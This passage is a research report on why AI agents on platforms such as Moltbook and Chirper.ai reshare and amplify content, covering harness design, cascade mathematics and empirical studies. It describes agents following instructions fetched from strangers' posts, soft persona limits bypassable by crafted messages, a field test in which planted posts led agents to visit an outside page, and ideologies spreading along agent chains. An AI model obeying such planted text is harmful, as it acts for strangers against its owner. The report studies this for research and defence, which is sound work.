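# Why AI agents reshare, amplify and respond to content

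## What does it mean for an AI agent to pass on or amplify content?

An AI agent is a large language model, a program trained to continue text, that runs in a loop with tools, instructions and often a memory, so it can take actions as well as give answers. These agents now read feeds, write posts, vote, retell news and message one another. An agent passes content on when it sends an item to others, either copied or reworded. It amplifies content when anything it does increases how many others see the item. A vote can do this without repeating any of the content.

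An agent that shares a post puts it in front of other agents, each of which may share it in turn. Researchers call the resulting sequence a cascade. Much of the theory of cascades comes from work on people. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) point out that researchers can rarely measure directly how a person responds to their social surroundings, but can describe the same surroundings to an agent as often as they like and count the answers.

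### From a feed to an action

A language model runs only when it is called. The software around it, called the harness, calls the model, gives it text, stores its files and carries out the actions specified in its output. A widely used example is OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that Peter Steinberger built to work through the owner's messaging apps. At the end of January, when Willison (2026) described it in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, OpenClaw was two months old and had more than 114,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub.

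After a standard setup, a scheduled check wakes an OpenClaw agent every 30 minutes, according to the OpenClaw documentation page *Heartbeat migration*. The harness then assembles the context, all the text the model will process in that call. The context starts with the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions. At the start of a session, OpenClaw inserts plain text files into this prompt, including AGENTS.md (operating instructions), SOUL.md (persona, tone and boundaries) and USER.md (a profile of the owner). The instruction for the check follows, along with any conversation already under way. The model may then output a tool request. Willison lists tools for reading and writing files, running shell commands, searching the web and operating a browser. If the request is to fetch a feed, the harness fetches it, adds its text to the context and calls the model again. A stranger's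 post is now in the same text as the owner's instructions. The model's next output may be a request to like, repost or reply to the post, which the harness also carries out. If there is nothing to report, the model can return NO_REPLY and the check ends silently.

A new session starts without the old conversation, so the agent relies on files to carry information over. The default instructions in OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template* have the agent keep daily notes, maintain a curated file of lasting facts called MEMORY.md, and write lessons back into AGENTS.md itself. The agent can also edit its persona file. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* includes the line "This file is yours to evolve", along with a request to tell the user about any change. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), which examined the June version of the code, reports that the host software controls which files enter the system prompt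 and how much space they get, but the model can write what is in them. Text that the model writes after one decision may therefore influence later ones.

The default files tell the agent to ask before any public action that the user did not request, and to stay quiet in a group chat when someone has already answered or when its reply would amount to "yeah". No code enforces these instructions. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) classes the limits in SOUL.md as a soft constraint, which works only through the model's interpretation and can be bypassed by a well-crafted message. Other instructions encourage activity. To join Moltbook, a social network for agents, an agent installs a file that tells it to return every four hours or more, fetch new instructions from the site and follow them.

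Experimenters often simplify this arrangement. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses a small harness modelled on OpenClaw. The harness gives the agent a start prompt, lets it act for a set number of turns, and then wipes its context. By default, only two files carry over: MEMORY.md, which starts empty, and SOUL.md, whose text goes into the system prompt.

### What each response does to visibility

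*Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (Peng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) simulates a platform modelled on the Chinese service Sina Weibo. Each time one of the 558 agents became active, it received its own profile, its eight most recent interactions, and a set of posts with their like and reshare counts. It could read, like, repost or quote them.

A like raises a count on the original post, so it affects spread only through how later readers respond to that count. A repost creates a new post that repeats the original under the reposter's name, and the recommendation system can place that new post in other feeds. A quote also creates a new post, with the agent's own commentary added. Peng and colleagues left comments out of the simulation because a comment usually stays in the thread beneath the post and doesn't appear as a new item in anyone's feed. (On a platform that ranks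 posts by their number of replies, a comment would still amplify the post, even if it disputed it.) A direct message goes to a chosen recipient without changing a public count or entering a feed, but it can still spread an idea. In one experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, direct messages were the first agent's only tool, and in some runs its idea still took hold among the other five members of a coding team.

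In the Weibo-like simulation by Peng and colleagues, reading made up between 73.1% and 98.0% of the agents' actions across the twelve conditions. When agents weren't told which responses were typical, likes accounted for 4.1% to 9.5% of actions, quotes for 0.7% to 4.2%, and plain reposts for less than 0.2%, so an agent that redistributed a post nearly always added words to it. The simulation used one small model, Qwen-8B, and the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Still, treating "engagement" as a single quantity can mislead, because two groups of agents with the same engagement rate can put very different numbers of new posts into circulation.

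Peng and colleagues analyse the decision in two stages, first whether the agent engages at all and then how. These stages come from their statistical analysis. The model produced one action from the full set, and nothing in the data shows that it decided to engage before choosing a specific action, such as a like.

### Selecting, altering and keeping

A repost shows that an agent selected an item, but not whether the agent would have preserved the meaning if it had rewritten the item, or whether it will bring the item up again later. Selection, alteration and persistence can vary independently, and experiments differ in which of them they allow.

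Baumann and Starnini isolate how agents select content. Their agents see a fixed post and answer YES or NO in separate queries, with no record of their earlier decisions. In *Learning dynamics from online-offline systems of LLM agents*, Tian, Mohler and colleagues (2026) also pass the same news text from neighbour to neighbour. Designs like these give clean estimates of what agents choose, and the wording cannot drift because the text is fixed.

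An agent alters an item as soon as it has to put it in its own words. Whether the item persists depends on what the agent writes down and when the harness reloads it. OpenClaw's default rules, for example, restrict MEMORY.md to direct chats with the owner, so a claim the agent has stored there may be unavailable to it in group conversations.

All of this could happen together in the chains of agents that Papadopoulos and colleagues studied. In these chains, one agent exchanges messages with another, then the harness wipes both contexts and the recipient meets a new agent. When the researchers followed ideologies along the chains, they counted a transmission as successful if the recipient's files held content that the agent was likely to pass on, whether or not the original ideology had survived. They tested for the ideology separately by questioning the agents. One message began as praise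 of the American technological ecosystem and, after several retellings, became a concern for the stability of the x86 and Linux infrastructure on which the agents ran. In a chain where the original ideology faded in this way, the transmission rate did not fall with it. A researcher who counted only transmissions would therefore have missed the decay of the original message, which is a separate process from whether agents keep passing content on.

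### Sharing probability and reproduction number

The sharing probability is the chance that an agent shares a given item at one exposure, under stated conditions. An exposure is one occasion on which the item is in the agent's context and the agent could act on it. Baumann and Starnini write it as

f(m, k) = P(share at a single exposure | m of k followed accounts have shared)

and estimate it by putting an identical prompt to the model 200 times and taking the fraction of YES answers. The conditions are part of the quantity. Their prompt also instructs the model to act as a user who tries to maximise engagement, and the figures hold for agents with that instruction. In principle, they note, the response can depend on everything in the prompt, including the post, the agent's memory, its persona and its incentives, and on the model as well.

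Tian and colleagues gave OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 32 different personality descriptions and repeatedly asked it whether to share reports of protests and violence. The personalities fell into two groups, with average sharing rates of about 5% and 82%. The model dates from 2023, and newer ones may react less sharply to such descriptions. Even so, a model's probability of sharing depends on the personality it is given and the situation it is in, so a single figure can't describe it.

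Repeated exposure also makes an agent more likely to share an item. If the agent has a 4% chance of sharing the item each time it sees it, and sees it five times with nothing else changed, the chance that it shares at least once is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%. In real cascades, though, later exposures usually come with higher visible counts.

To get from one agent to a population, researchers borrow a quantity from epidemiology. The reproduction number R is the average number of others that one affected agent goes on to affect, in the definition that *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) uses for populations of agents. For sharing, it is the number of agents that one share exposes, multiplied by their sharing probability:

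R = n × p

If an item reaches 20 new agents with every share, and each of them shares it with probability 4%, then each share leads on average to R = 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 further shares. Those lead to 0.64 more, and so on, so the item dies out after an average of five shares, including the original. At a probability of 6%, R is 1.2, and the expected number of new shares grows by 20% each round, reaching about six in the tenth round and 38 in the twentieth. An experimenter could easily miss this difference of two percentage points in a few dozen trials, yet it determines whether the item dies out or can keep spreading.

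R is an average, so an item can die out even when R is above 1. If each of the 20 agents independently has a 6% chance of resharing, about two thirds of items that start from a single share die out by chance. Sharing is also often uneven. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a few agents did most of the spreading. R also falls as fewer unexposed agents remain.

The threshold for spread is R = 1, which means a sharing probability of 1/n for an agent with n contacts. That is 5% with 20 contacts and 1% with 100. Papadopoulos and colleagues give the equivalent rule that an idea that passes on with probability p tends to spread exponentially if agents interact with more than 1/p others. The personalities in Tian and colleagues' study fall on both sides of the threshold. Their agents all used the same model and had five neighbours each. If each share reached five agents who had not yet seen the content,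 R would be about 0.27 in a population drawn from the reluctant group and about 4.1 in one drawn from the eager group.

Whether an item spreads also depends on how long agents keep sharing it. Suppose the hypothetical agents at 4% keep the item in a file and share it a second time, with another 20 agents. Each now exposes 40 others, R doubles to 1.6, and an item that would have died out can grow, although no agent is more likely to share at a given exposure. In Tian and colleagues' mathematical model, engaged agents never stop exposing their neighbours. The share of engaged agents, E, grows at the rate kτUE, where k is the number of contacts per agent, τ is the transmission rate along each link, and U is the share not yet engaged. Any positive transmission rate therefore ends with everyone engaged. The threshold at R = 1 exists only where each sharer exposes a limited number of others.

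### Where to look for a cause

Suppose an agent reposts an item that shows 900 likes. Researchers can look for an explanation in the prompt, in the model's training, or in the computation between prompt and output. To test the prompt, they can remove the like count, leave everything else unchanged and run the case many times. If the agent then shares the item less often, the count was a cause. Training may also explain the repost. The model may have learned from human writing that people pass on popular things, or a later stage of training may have rewarded agreement with others. Researchers could test this by giving the same prompt to models trained differently. To study the computation, they can use linear probes, which read a property from the model's internal values, to find which values represent the count. They can then use steering to alter those values and see whether the agent's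 choice changes.

These explanations are compatible. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, argue that the behaviour of groups of agents comes from an interaction between what pre-training instilled and the social context. They liken this to psychology's old dispute over whether the person or the situation explains conduct. The two factors interact in the model's internal computation, because the trained network processes the prompt.

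How deep an explanation has to go depends on its use. Baumann and Starnini predicted the cascades in their simulations from measured responses, without examining the model's internals. That is enough when new situations resemble the measured ones, but much less useful for an untested kind of prompt or a model that has been trained further. Self-edited files add a complication. If a line in SOUL.md makes an agent more likely to share, and the model wrote that line last week after reading a post, then an explanation based on the prompt still has to explain why the model wrote the line.

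An agent's explanation of its own behavior needs the same testing as any other hypothesis about the cause. Tian and colleagues had their agents give reasons after the simulation, and the reasons fitted the assigned personalities. An agent with low openness, for instance, might cite a wish to avoid controversial topics. Such a reason may be accurate, but it is further output from a model that has the personality description in its context.

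Researchers use "mechanism" and "mechanistic" for all of these levels. Peng and colleagues use "engagement mechanisms" to mean regular relations between a situation and a response, such as fewer reactions when the feed is longer. Ferrarotti and colleagues describe mechanisms of approval and exclusion that strengthen or weaken behaviour over time, which is an account of learning. In interpretability research, which studies what happens inside models, a mechanism is a computation that produces the output. Below, this report uses "mechanistic" only in this last sense and refers to the effects of prompt cues and the effects of training by those names.

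## What do agents do on a social network of their own?

Moltbook is a Reddit-style forum intended for AI agents, typically ones that run on OpenClaw. It opened in late January 2026. Agents can post in topic communities called submolts, comment on posts or other comments, vote up or down, and follow other agents. The site can rank posts by their vote scores. Researchers don't describe a repost feature, so an agent can amplify a post by upvoting it but can reshare it only by writing the content out again.

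Meta bought the site in March. On 1 October the site listed 2.92 million registered agents, of which 214,000 had a verified human owner, according to *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), an analysis by the Brazilian business magazine Exame. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers the public record from the site's opening to 6 October and counts 4,189,979 posts and 19,617,496 comments, but only 184,909 agents that had ever posted or commented. About 124,000 agents were active in the busiest week, soon after launch, and weekly activity has since fallen by more than 90% from that number. The site still gets roughly 10,000 new posts a day, but only a few dozen agents a day post or comment for the first time.

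In Exame's sample of 12,225 posts from June to September, ten accounts had written 52% of the posts. When the site first went viral, the top ten at the time had written 6%. Three accounts posted about once every three minutes, although the site's published limit is one post per half hour. Posts with words about consciousness or existence fell from 5.4% of the sample to 1.1%, while posts about building agents rose from 15.7% to 27.6%. Because a few accounts write so many of the posts, this shift may come from how their owners configured them, so it is weak evidence that agents in general lost interest in consciousness.

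### Busy threads with little conversation

In aggregate, Moltbook looks much like a human forum. De Marzo and colleagues found that its activity is heavy-tailed, with many posts getting little attention and a very small number getting thousands of comments. Among posts with at least 100 comments, the number of posts with x comments falls roughly as x^−2.22. This is somewhat steeper than on Reddit, where the exponent is 1.7 to 1.9. A lognormal curve fits the Moltbook data better than a power law. Attention also fades as a post ages. The percentage growth in its comments each half hour is roughly inversely proportional to its age, as earlier work found on Twitter.

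Such resemblances are poor evidence of how agents choose. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, points out that heavy tails and short paths between members arise in many networks, including ones where members just react to whatever is most visible. He examined Moltbook's first three and a half days, with 6,159 agents, 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. The mean comment depth was 1.07, where 1 is a direct reply to the post, and 93.5% of comments got no reply.

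Threads have stayed shallow since. In De Marzo and colleagues' data, discussions with 25 or more comments typically go three levels deep, and larger ones get wider but hardly any deeper. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) analysed the first 40 days and found that the original poster never returned in 91.4% of threads with comments.

Agents also seldom reply to those who reply to them. Researchers measure this as reciprocity, the share of links between accounts that are returned. Published values differ widely, partly because the studies count different links. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) could retrieve only top-level comments, so it counted no return link when an author answered commenters inside their own thread.

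| Study | Period in 2026 | Posts | Comments | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | 13,875 | 115,031 | 19.7% |
| Price and colleagues | 28 January–8 February | 20,040 | 192,410 | about 1% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | 1,312,238 | 6.7 million | 3.3% |

Holtz cites 30% to 70% for some human networks. His own figure for Moltbook is close to the 22% that Zerhoudi and colleagues cite for follower links on Twitter, but the figure from the later, larger dataset is well below both.

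Much of the text on the site repeats. In Holtz's data, 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates, and seven templates accounted for 16.1% of everything written. The remaining messages had few words in common, so texts spread by exact copying and seldom by paraphrase. Some of this copying may not be agents resharing what they read, since three of the seven templates promoted cryptocurrency or other ways to make money. A count of copies does not show whether thousands of agents each picked up a text or a few scripts posted it thousands of times.

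### Votes that lag behind comments

The clearest difference from human forums concerns votes. On Reddit, posts with ten times as many comments have about ten times as many upvotes. On Moltbook, De Marzo and colleagues found that average upvotes U grow with the number of comments C as

U ∝ C^0.79

so ten times the comments bring only about six times the upvotes. They tested four explanations and rejected them all. Downvotes made up just 0.31% of votes, too few to matter. The exponent stayed below 1 whether the author's standing on the site was low, middling or high. Upvotes did not stop long before comments either: after one day, posts had 99.4% of the upvotes and 98.3% of the comments they would have after three. Nor did argumentative threads account for the gap.

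Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the scarcity of votes to the routine that the site gives its agents, which led them to comment but never included upvoting as an explicit step. This cannot explain the exponent, because, as De Marzo and colleagues note, a uniformly lower tendency to upvote would reduce every count in the same proportion and leave the exponent at 1. Whatever changes the exponent must have a stronger effect in larger threads.

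The four tests don't rule out repeated comments by the same agents as an explanation. An agent can comment on a post many times, but a second upvote from the same agent can cancel the first, according to *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, a report on the site by the security company Zenity Labs. If agents return more often to larger threads, their repeat visits would add comments there without adding upvotes. De Marzo and colleagues filtered out threads with fewer than one distinct author per five comments, so a thread with an average of four comments per author could remain. The repetition would have to happen quickly, because the exponent was already below 1 when the crawler first recorded a post, usually within a day. Comparing upvotes with the number of distinct commenters, instead of the number of comments, would test this explanation.

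### Output that does not follow votes or reading

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether votes and other agents' posts influence what an agent writes later. They converted each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. To study votes, they divided each agent's posts into successive batches, for example of ten, and picked out the 30% of posts in each batch with the highest net votes and the 30% with the lowest. They then measured whether the next batch had moved towards the high-scoring posts and away from the low-scoring ones, and repeated the calculation with the scores randomly shuffled. The real and shuffled scores produced almost the same distribution of movements, and the average movement was about zero.

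One study examined how reading affects what agents write by comparing an agent's posts before and after each time it commented on a post, for example 20 on each side. On average, the later posts were no closer in meaning to the post it had commented on than the earlier ones were. The result was much the same for posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on.

Both tests look for lasting changes in an agent's topics and style. They would probably miss an agent that passed on one item among 20 posts about other things, because a single post hardly changes the average. Any lack of adaptation may also come from the harness. If vote counts never enter an agent's context, or its notes don't keep them, the agent can't adapt to them, even if the model would otherwise do so.

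De Marzo and colleagues suggest that the site's statistical regularities arise because agents follow majorities and favour popular content, and they cite their own separate work on copying. Li and colleagues' results don't rule this out, since an agent could choose to comment in popular threads without changing what it posts. But many comments on a popular post don't show that its popularity attracted them, because every agent may have been shown the same post.

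### How the site itself produces responses

Most visits to Moltbook happen on a schedule, and on each visit agents fetch a checklist of instructions. On 5 February the site shortened its requested interval between visits from at least four hours to 30 minutes. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the site's instruction files to date six changes, then compared activity before and after each one. After the switch to half-hourly visits, new posts multiplied faster than comments, and the share of posts that received any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0%. Nothing suggests that the models had become more selective within a week.

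Posting fell by 48% after a complete redesign of the checklist around 1 March. These comparisons have no control group, and other things changed at the same time. In mid-February, a new line in the instructions told agents not to promote cryptocurrency in the largest community. Posts promoting it there then fell by 83%, from 24,055 to 4,167 a day. But their share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, so all the other posts must have fallen by nearly 80% too. The new line can therefore explain only a little of the drop.

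The posts an agent sees on a visit depend on how the site ranks them. Zenity Labs saw posts that had stayed near the top of the "Hot" feed for more than 17 days, although the ranking formula in the site's public code should push old posts down. In the feed of new posts, automated posts pushed an ordinary post out of the top 15 in less than a minute. An agent that visited on a schedule therefore saw the same few posts repeatedly and had little chance of seeing most others. De Marzo and colleagues found that attention fades as posts age, but that finding comes from threads with fewer than 100 comments, so it does not cover the posts that stayed at the top. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 59.6% of posts had no comments, but many of those may have gone unread.

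The same problem affects comparisons of content. Posts that drew a response averaged 147 words, against 34 for those that drew none. Agents may respond more to longer posts, but nearly two thirds of the posts in the largest community were short automated messages for creating crypto tokens, which could account for much of the difference.

An account does not necessarily represent an independent agent either. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the security firm Wiz had found about 17,000 people controlling the 1.5 million agents then registered, an average of 88 each. Zerhoudi and colleagues, however, found that 99.99% of the 106,916 owner accounts on X (formerly Twitter) that they could link to agents had exactly one agent. The two counts cover different populations, and one person could control many agents through separate X accounts. Zenity Labs found it easy to create additional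 X accounts, and 71.1% of the owner accounts had a default picture and no description.

Some operators used their accounts to flood threads with comments. De Marzo and colleagues identified 33,578 flooded posts, which were 0.8% of the total but held about half of all the comments they had stored. They excluded these posts from their analysis.

People can also determine what an individual agent writes. An owner can tell an OpenClaw agent to publish an exact text, or schedule posts. In a sample of comments on popular posts, Exame found 651 that contained apparent instructions or drafts, left in by mistake. These show that the kind of comment had been specified, but not by whom or what.

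### A post with 99,463 comments

Zerhoudi and colleagues describe a post with two upvotes whose page data listed 99,463 comments, of which their crawler retrieved 25,786. They do not trace every comment to its cause, but some arithmetic shows how agents could produce that total without liking the post.

An agent that checks the site every half hour makes 48 visits a day. If the post stays at the top for 17 days, the agent sees it 816 times. At one comment per visit, 122 agents could produce all of the post's comments. If each agent commented on only one visit in ten, it would take about 1,200 agents. If the ranking replaced the post after a day, the original 122 agents, commenting on every visit, would leave fewer than 6,000 comments.

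Someone with many accounts could reach the total faster. The site's rules allow 100 comments a day per account, so a person with 88 accounts could post 8,800 a day and reach it in under 12 days. Some accounts appear to have avoided the limits altogether. The most active persistent account in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data produced 58,995 posts and comments in at most 40 days, with half the gaps between them no longer than 0.012 seconds. An owner's standing instruction to comment on whatever is at the top of the feed would also be enough to produce these comments, without the model judging the post.

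Cancelled votes could partly explain why there were only two upvotes, but they are unlikely to be the only reason. An agent that upvotes on all 816 visits ends up with no vote, because every second upvote cancels the one before it and 816 is even. If 122 agents each voted several times, and were as likely to stop on an odd vote as on an even one, about 60 votes would remain. Most of the commenters probably never voted, as one would expect from scripts or from agents whose checklist did not mention voting.

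The number of comments on a post is the number of exposures multiplied by the chance of a comment at each one. This total of about 100,000 comments could come from about 100,000 exposures that almost all drew a comment, which would suggest a remarkable post. It could also come from ten million exposures with a response rate of 1%, which would suggest an ordinary post that agents could not avoid seeing.

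### A field test with a harmless link

Besides observing Moltbook, Zenity Labs posted links there to its own web page and recorded who visited. In less than a week, the page received more than 1,600 visits from more than 1,000 distinct internet addresses in over 70 countries. Text from strangers on Moltbook can therefore lead agents to act outside the site, not just comment on it. The number of agents that visited is less certain, since one agent can use several addresses and several agents can share one. The success rate is unknown because Zenity Labs could not see how many agents had a post in their context and ignored it.

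The company also tested posts on its own agents, which ran on several models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude. The agents interacted more with narrative posts than with crude instructions, which they largely ignored. The company gives no counts, so the size of the difference is unknown, and it may not hold for the mix of models and instructions on the live site.

In the field, other accounts began publishing variations of the company's posts. This is the closest Moltbook evidence to agents retelling something they had read, but it rests on a few examples and does not show whether the agents or their owners decided to reuse the material.

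### What the public record can settle

The public record shows what appeared on the site, when, and under which account. Researchers could use it to find the first appearance of a duplicated text and count the distinct accounts that later repeated it, which would help to distinguish wider uptake from a few scripts posting repeatedly. The timing of posts can also reveal automation. Changes to the site's instructions can serve as experiments, particularly if some agents receive them later than others and can act as a control group until then.

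To estimate how likely agents are to share a post, researchers also need to know which posts agents saw but didn't share, and none of these datasets includes that information. The researchers had no record of which posts each agent received. Price and colleagues note that the site's public interface gives vote totals without the voters' identities. The missing exposure data also limits what researchers can learn from Moltbook about which posts persuade agents and whether ideas there propagate themselves.

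To fill this gap, the site would have to log every visit, including the posts it served, their order, the counts displayed beside them, and whether and how the agent responded. The owner's harness would have to log the rest: the text that reached the model, the instructions and memory files loaded with it, the model version, and whether a schedule or a person started the session. With both sets of logs, researchers could calculate separate response rates for first and repeated exposures. They would still have to account for the ranking, which places posts that already have votes where agents are most likely to see them. Showing the same posts in random order to a subset of agents would separate the effect of a post's position from that of its content.

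## Which kinds of content are agents more likely to share?

Very few studies have shown agents two versions of a post that state the same facts but differ in one property, such as tone or length, to see which they prefer to share. Most of the evidence comes either from live platforms, where a post's content varies along with its author and its place in the feed, or from experiments in which models rate statements or choose products but don't share anything.

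An agent may like a text, judge it to be true or share it, and one of these responses doesn't guarantee another. A person, for example, may share an obviously false joke or accept a dull fact without repeating it. Baumann and Starnini asked agents directly whether they would share a post, but compared only four posts, all political. Peng and colleagues recorded likes and reposts, but varied the length of the feed and the prompt's description of typical behaviour, not the content.

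| Property of the content | Kind of evidence | Response measured |
|---|---|---|
| Topic and political stance | Correlation, plus a comparison of four posts | Comments, follows, hashtag use; sharing for the four posts |
| Emotional tone | Correlation | Comments, upvotes |
| Toxicity and harm | Correlation | Likes, views, comments, votes |
| Persuasive technique | Correlation | Comments |
| Novelty | Controlled manipulation | Ratings of truth, importance, interest and sentiment |
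| Length | Correlation | Comments, upvotes |
| Machine authorship | Controlled manipulation | Choice between two descriptions |
| Relevance to the agent's own situation | Conjecture | None |

### Novelty, and how judgements come apart

In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) controlled how often a model had already seen a statement. Four small models played social media users. Each read five feeds of four posts and could comment on a post, reshare it or ignore it. One statement appeared in all five feeds. The model then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 on truth, importance, interest or sentiment. Each of the 100 statements was repeated in some runs and new in others, so differences between statements can't explain the results. The table gives the average change in rating when a statement was repeated.

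| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Repetition raised Gemma's truth rating of a statement by almost a full point but barely raised its interest rating. Repetition would therefore help an item spread if Gemma's sharing depended on how true it rated the item, but would make almost no difference if it depended on interest. For GPT-5-nano, repetition lowered interest ratings and left truth ratings unchanged, so it might share a familiar item slightly less. Bouleimen and colleagues report the ratings but not the reshares, so their data can't show which rating sharing depends on.

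The surrounding posts mattered too. Differences between feeds accounted for 25% of the variation in ratings, about as much as differences between the statements themselves (24%). An effect of content measured in one feed may therefore be weaker or absent in another.

### A preference for machine-written text

Of all the properties of content, machine authorship has the best controlled evidence. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave five models pairs of descriptions, one written by a person and one by a language model, and asked which item to recommend. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The prompts did not reveal who had written each description, and the models saw each pair in both orders.

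When GPT-4 wrote the machine version, the models chose it 89% of the time for products, 78% for papers and 70% for films. Human judges chose it 36%, 61% and 58% of the time. With text from GPT-3.5, the gap was again largest for products (66% for models, 29% for humans) and almost disappeared for films (56% and 57%). The human figures come from only 13 research assistants, with six for each kind of item, but the gap for products is too large to be explained by a few unusual judges.

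The product comparison also comes closest to holding the facts fixed. GPT-4 first reduced each human listing to a list of features, and the models wrote their descriptions from the title and that list without seeing the original prose. For papers, the models wrote abstracts from the full text, with a length limit to keep them from being two or three times as long as the human ones. For films, the models had only the title and year, so the human and model summaries could differ in what they said about the plot as well as in style.

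*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) suggests that models have similar tastes in text, with little extra preference for their own writing. Żatuchin recomputed the results from the 21,828 valid choices in the public data. All five models favoured GPT-4's product descriptions, at rates from 77% to 95%. Models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected from the text's general appeal and the chooser's general leanings (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The analysis had a 97% chance of detecting a five-point preference for a model's own text, so a large preference is unlikely for these models, all of which date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and declares this as a competing interest.

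Xu, Li and Jiang got a different answer to this narrower question when they tested models that screen résumés, in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*. Their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), reports a self-preference bias of 68% to 88% against human-written résumés. It also says that models preferred their own résumés to those of other models. Both lines of work find that models prefer machine-written text to human text, but they disagree about whether a model's own text has a further advantage. That may depend on the task.

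Familiarity could explain why models prefer similar content. Żatuchin reviews a study which found that models score a text higher when they can easily predict its wording, whoever wrote it. Another study in the review found that rewriting two answers in the same style cut a model's preference for its own answer by a third to a half. A model can show these preferences without recognising the author.

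Two findings limit how far these results carry over to feeds. First, many choices depended on the order of the pair. In the runs that recorded position, a model picked the same position both times, whatever the text, for a median of 40% of items. Second, *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier round of tests in which the smallest model chose machine-written text only 50% to 56% of the time, which is close to chance. Nobody seems to have tested whether the preference extends to sharing. If it does, it would matter most in feeds that mix human and machine posts, because nearly every post on an agent-only network would have the same advantage.

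### Chirper.ai: similar agents, toxic posts and a reflective prompt

On Chirper.ai, a social network modelled on X, every account is an agent with a memory. Most agents start from a short persona text called a backstory. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million English posts by about 32,000 of these agents from April 2023 to May 2024. The agents could post, search, like, dislike, reply and follow. They had no repost button, so the study contains no direct record of resharing.

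Hashemi and Macy first looked for homophily, the tendency of similar individuals to connect. They represented each agent by the average embedding of its posts. Agents in the same community were 1.22 times as similar to each other as agents in different communities. When an agent followed an account, that account was on average 1.91 times as similar to the agent as the accounts it did not follow. This suggests that agents choose to follow accounts that post about the same topics they do, although the search and trending tools may have shown them those accounts.

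Hashemi and Macy then looked for social influence, meaning that agents change through contact with others. Agents' posts drifted away from their backstories over time, and the similarity between connected agents rose sixfold in a year. The rise also appeared among the 4,805 agents that had no backstory. Influence would produce this pattern, but so would the whole platform drifting towards one style. The platform's posts also became easier for an AI-text detector to identify as machine-written, which fits either explanation. A comparison with unconnected pairs over the same months would help to separate the two. Hashemi and Macy describe their work as descriptive, not causal.

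The results on toxicity are mixed. Google's Perspective API, a standard toxicity classifier, flagged at least one post by 31% of agents. On average, these agents received a fifth of a standard deviation more engagement than the rest. But an agent that posts often has more chances of being flagged, and may also have more followers. The engagement score added views to likes and comments, so it partly measures exposure.

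Comparing posts by the same agent removes some of these problems. Among agents with at least one toxic post, 80% got slightly more engagement on their non-toxic posts, while the other 20% got far more on their toxic ones. So toxicity doesn't attract attention in general, but it seems to for some accounts, perhaps because of their followers or topics. Agents also sorted themselves by toxicity less than people did. On a scale from 0 (random connections) to 1 (complete separation), the agents scored 0.064, compared with 0.125 and 0.150 for two human networks.

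Hashemi and Macy surveyed 500 agents that had posted toxic content, which is the part of their study closest to a sharing decision. They asked half of the agents whether they would be willing to share the same post again, and asked the other half the same question after telling them to consider how the post could affect other people's emotions. Agents that received this reflective prompt were 43% less willing. The survey measured only what agents said they would do with their own earlier posts, and no one checked whether their posting changed afterwards. The prompt may also have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. Still, the researchers changed only the prompt and not the posts, so how much weight agents give to a post's harm can depend on whether the instructions draw attention to it.

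### Persuasion on Moltbook

Jose, Nair and Greenstadt (2026), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook*, studied 673,127 posts and 879,606 comments. They used GPT-4o-mini to label each post as propaganda or not, and separately as political or not. A post counted as propaganda if it deliberately tried to shape attitudes or behaviour using recognisable rhetorical techniques, such as fear appeals, slogans or calls to action. Two experts then labelled 800 posts independently. On propaganda, the model agreed with each expert about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.64 and 0.67 between the model and the two experts, and 0.66 between the experts.

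The model labelled 6.3% of posts as propaganda, and these drew an average of 7.8 comments, against 7.0 for the rest. Both averages appear to leave out the 69% of posts that had no comments, since the dataset averages 7.2 comments per post with any comments but only 1.3 per post overall. The comparison therefore measures how long discussions became once they had started, not whether propaganda posts were more likely to start one.

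Even the small difference in comments may be due to active authors or a busy community. Ten agents wrote 24% of the posts that were both political and propaganda, and more than half of those posts appeared in the site's largest community. The propaganda label also combines many techniques with a judgement of intent, so it can't show whether, for example, a slogan works better than a fear appeal or than the narrative style that Zenity Labs' agents responded to.

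Comments on political propaganda posts didn't necessarily spread the message. Of these comments, 69% were neither political nor propaganda, and only 6.6% were both. Of the 347 agents that posted political propaganda at least twice in a single community, 71 mostly reused closely similar narratives, which puts more copies in circulation without any other agent deciding to share them.

### Tone and harm on Moltbook

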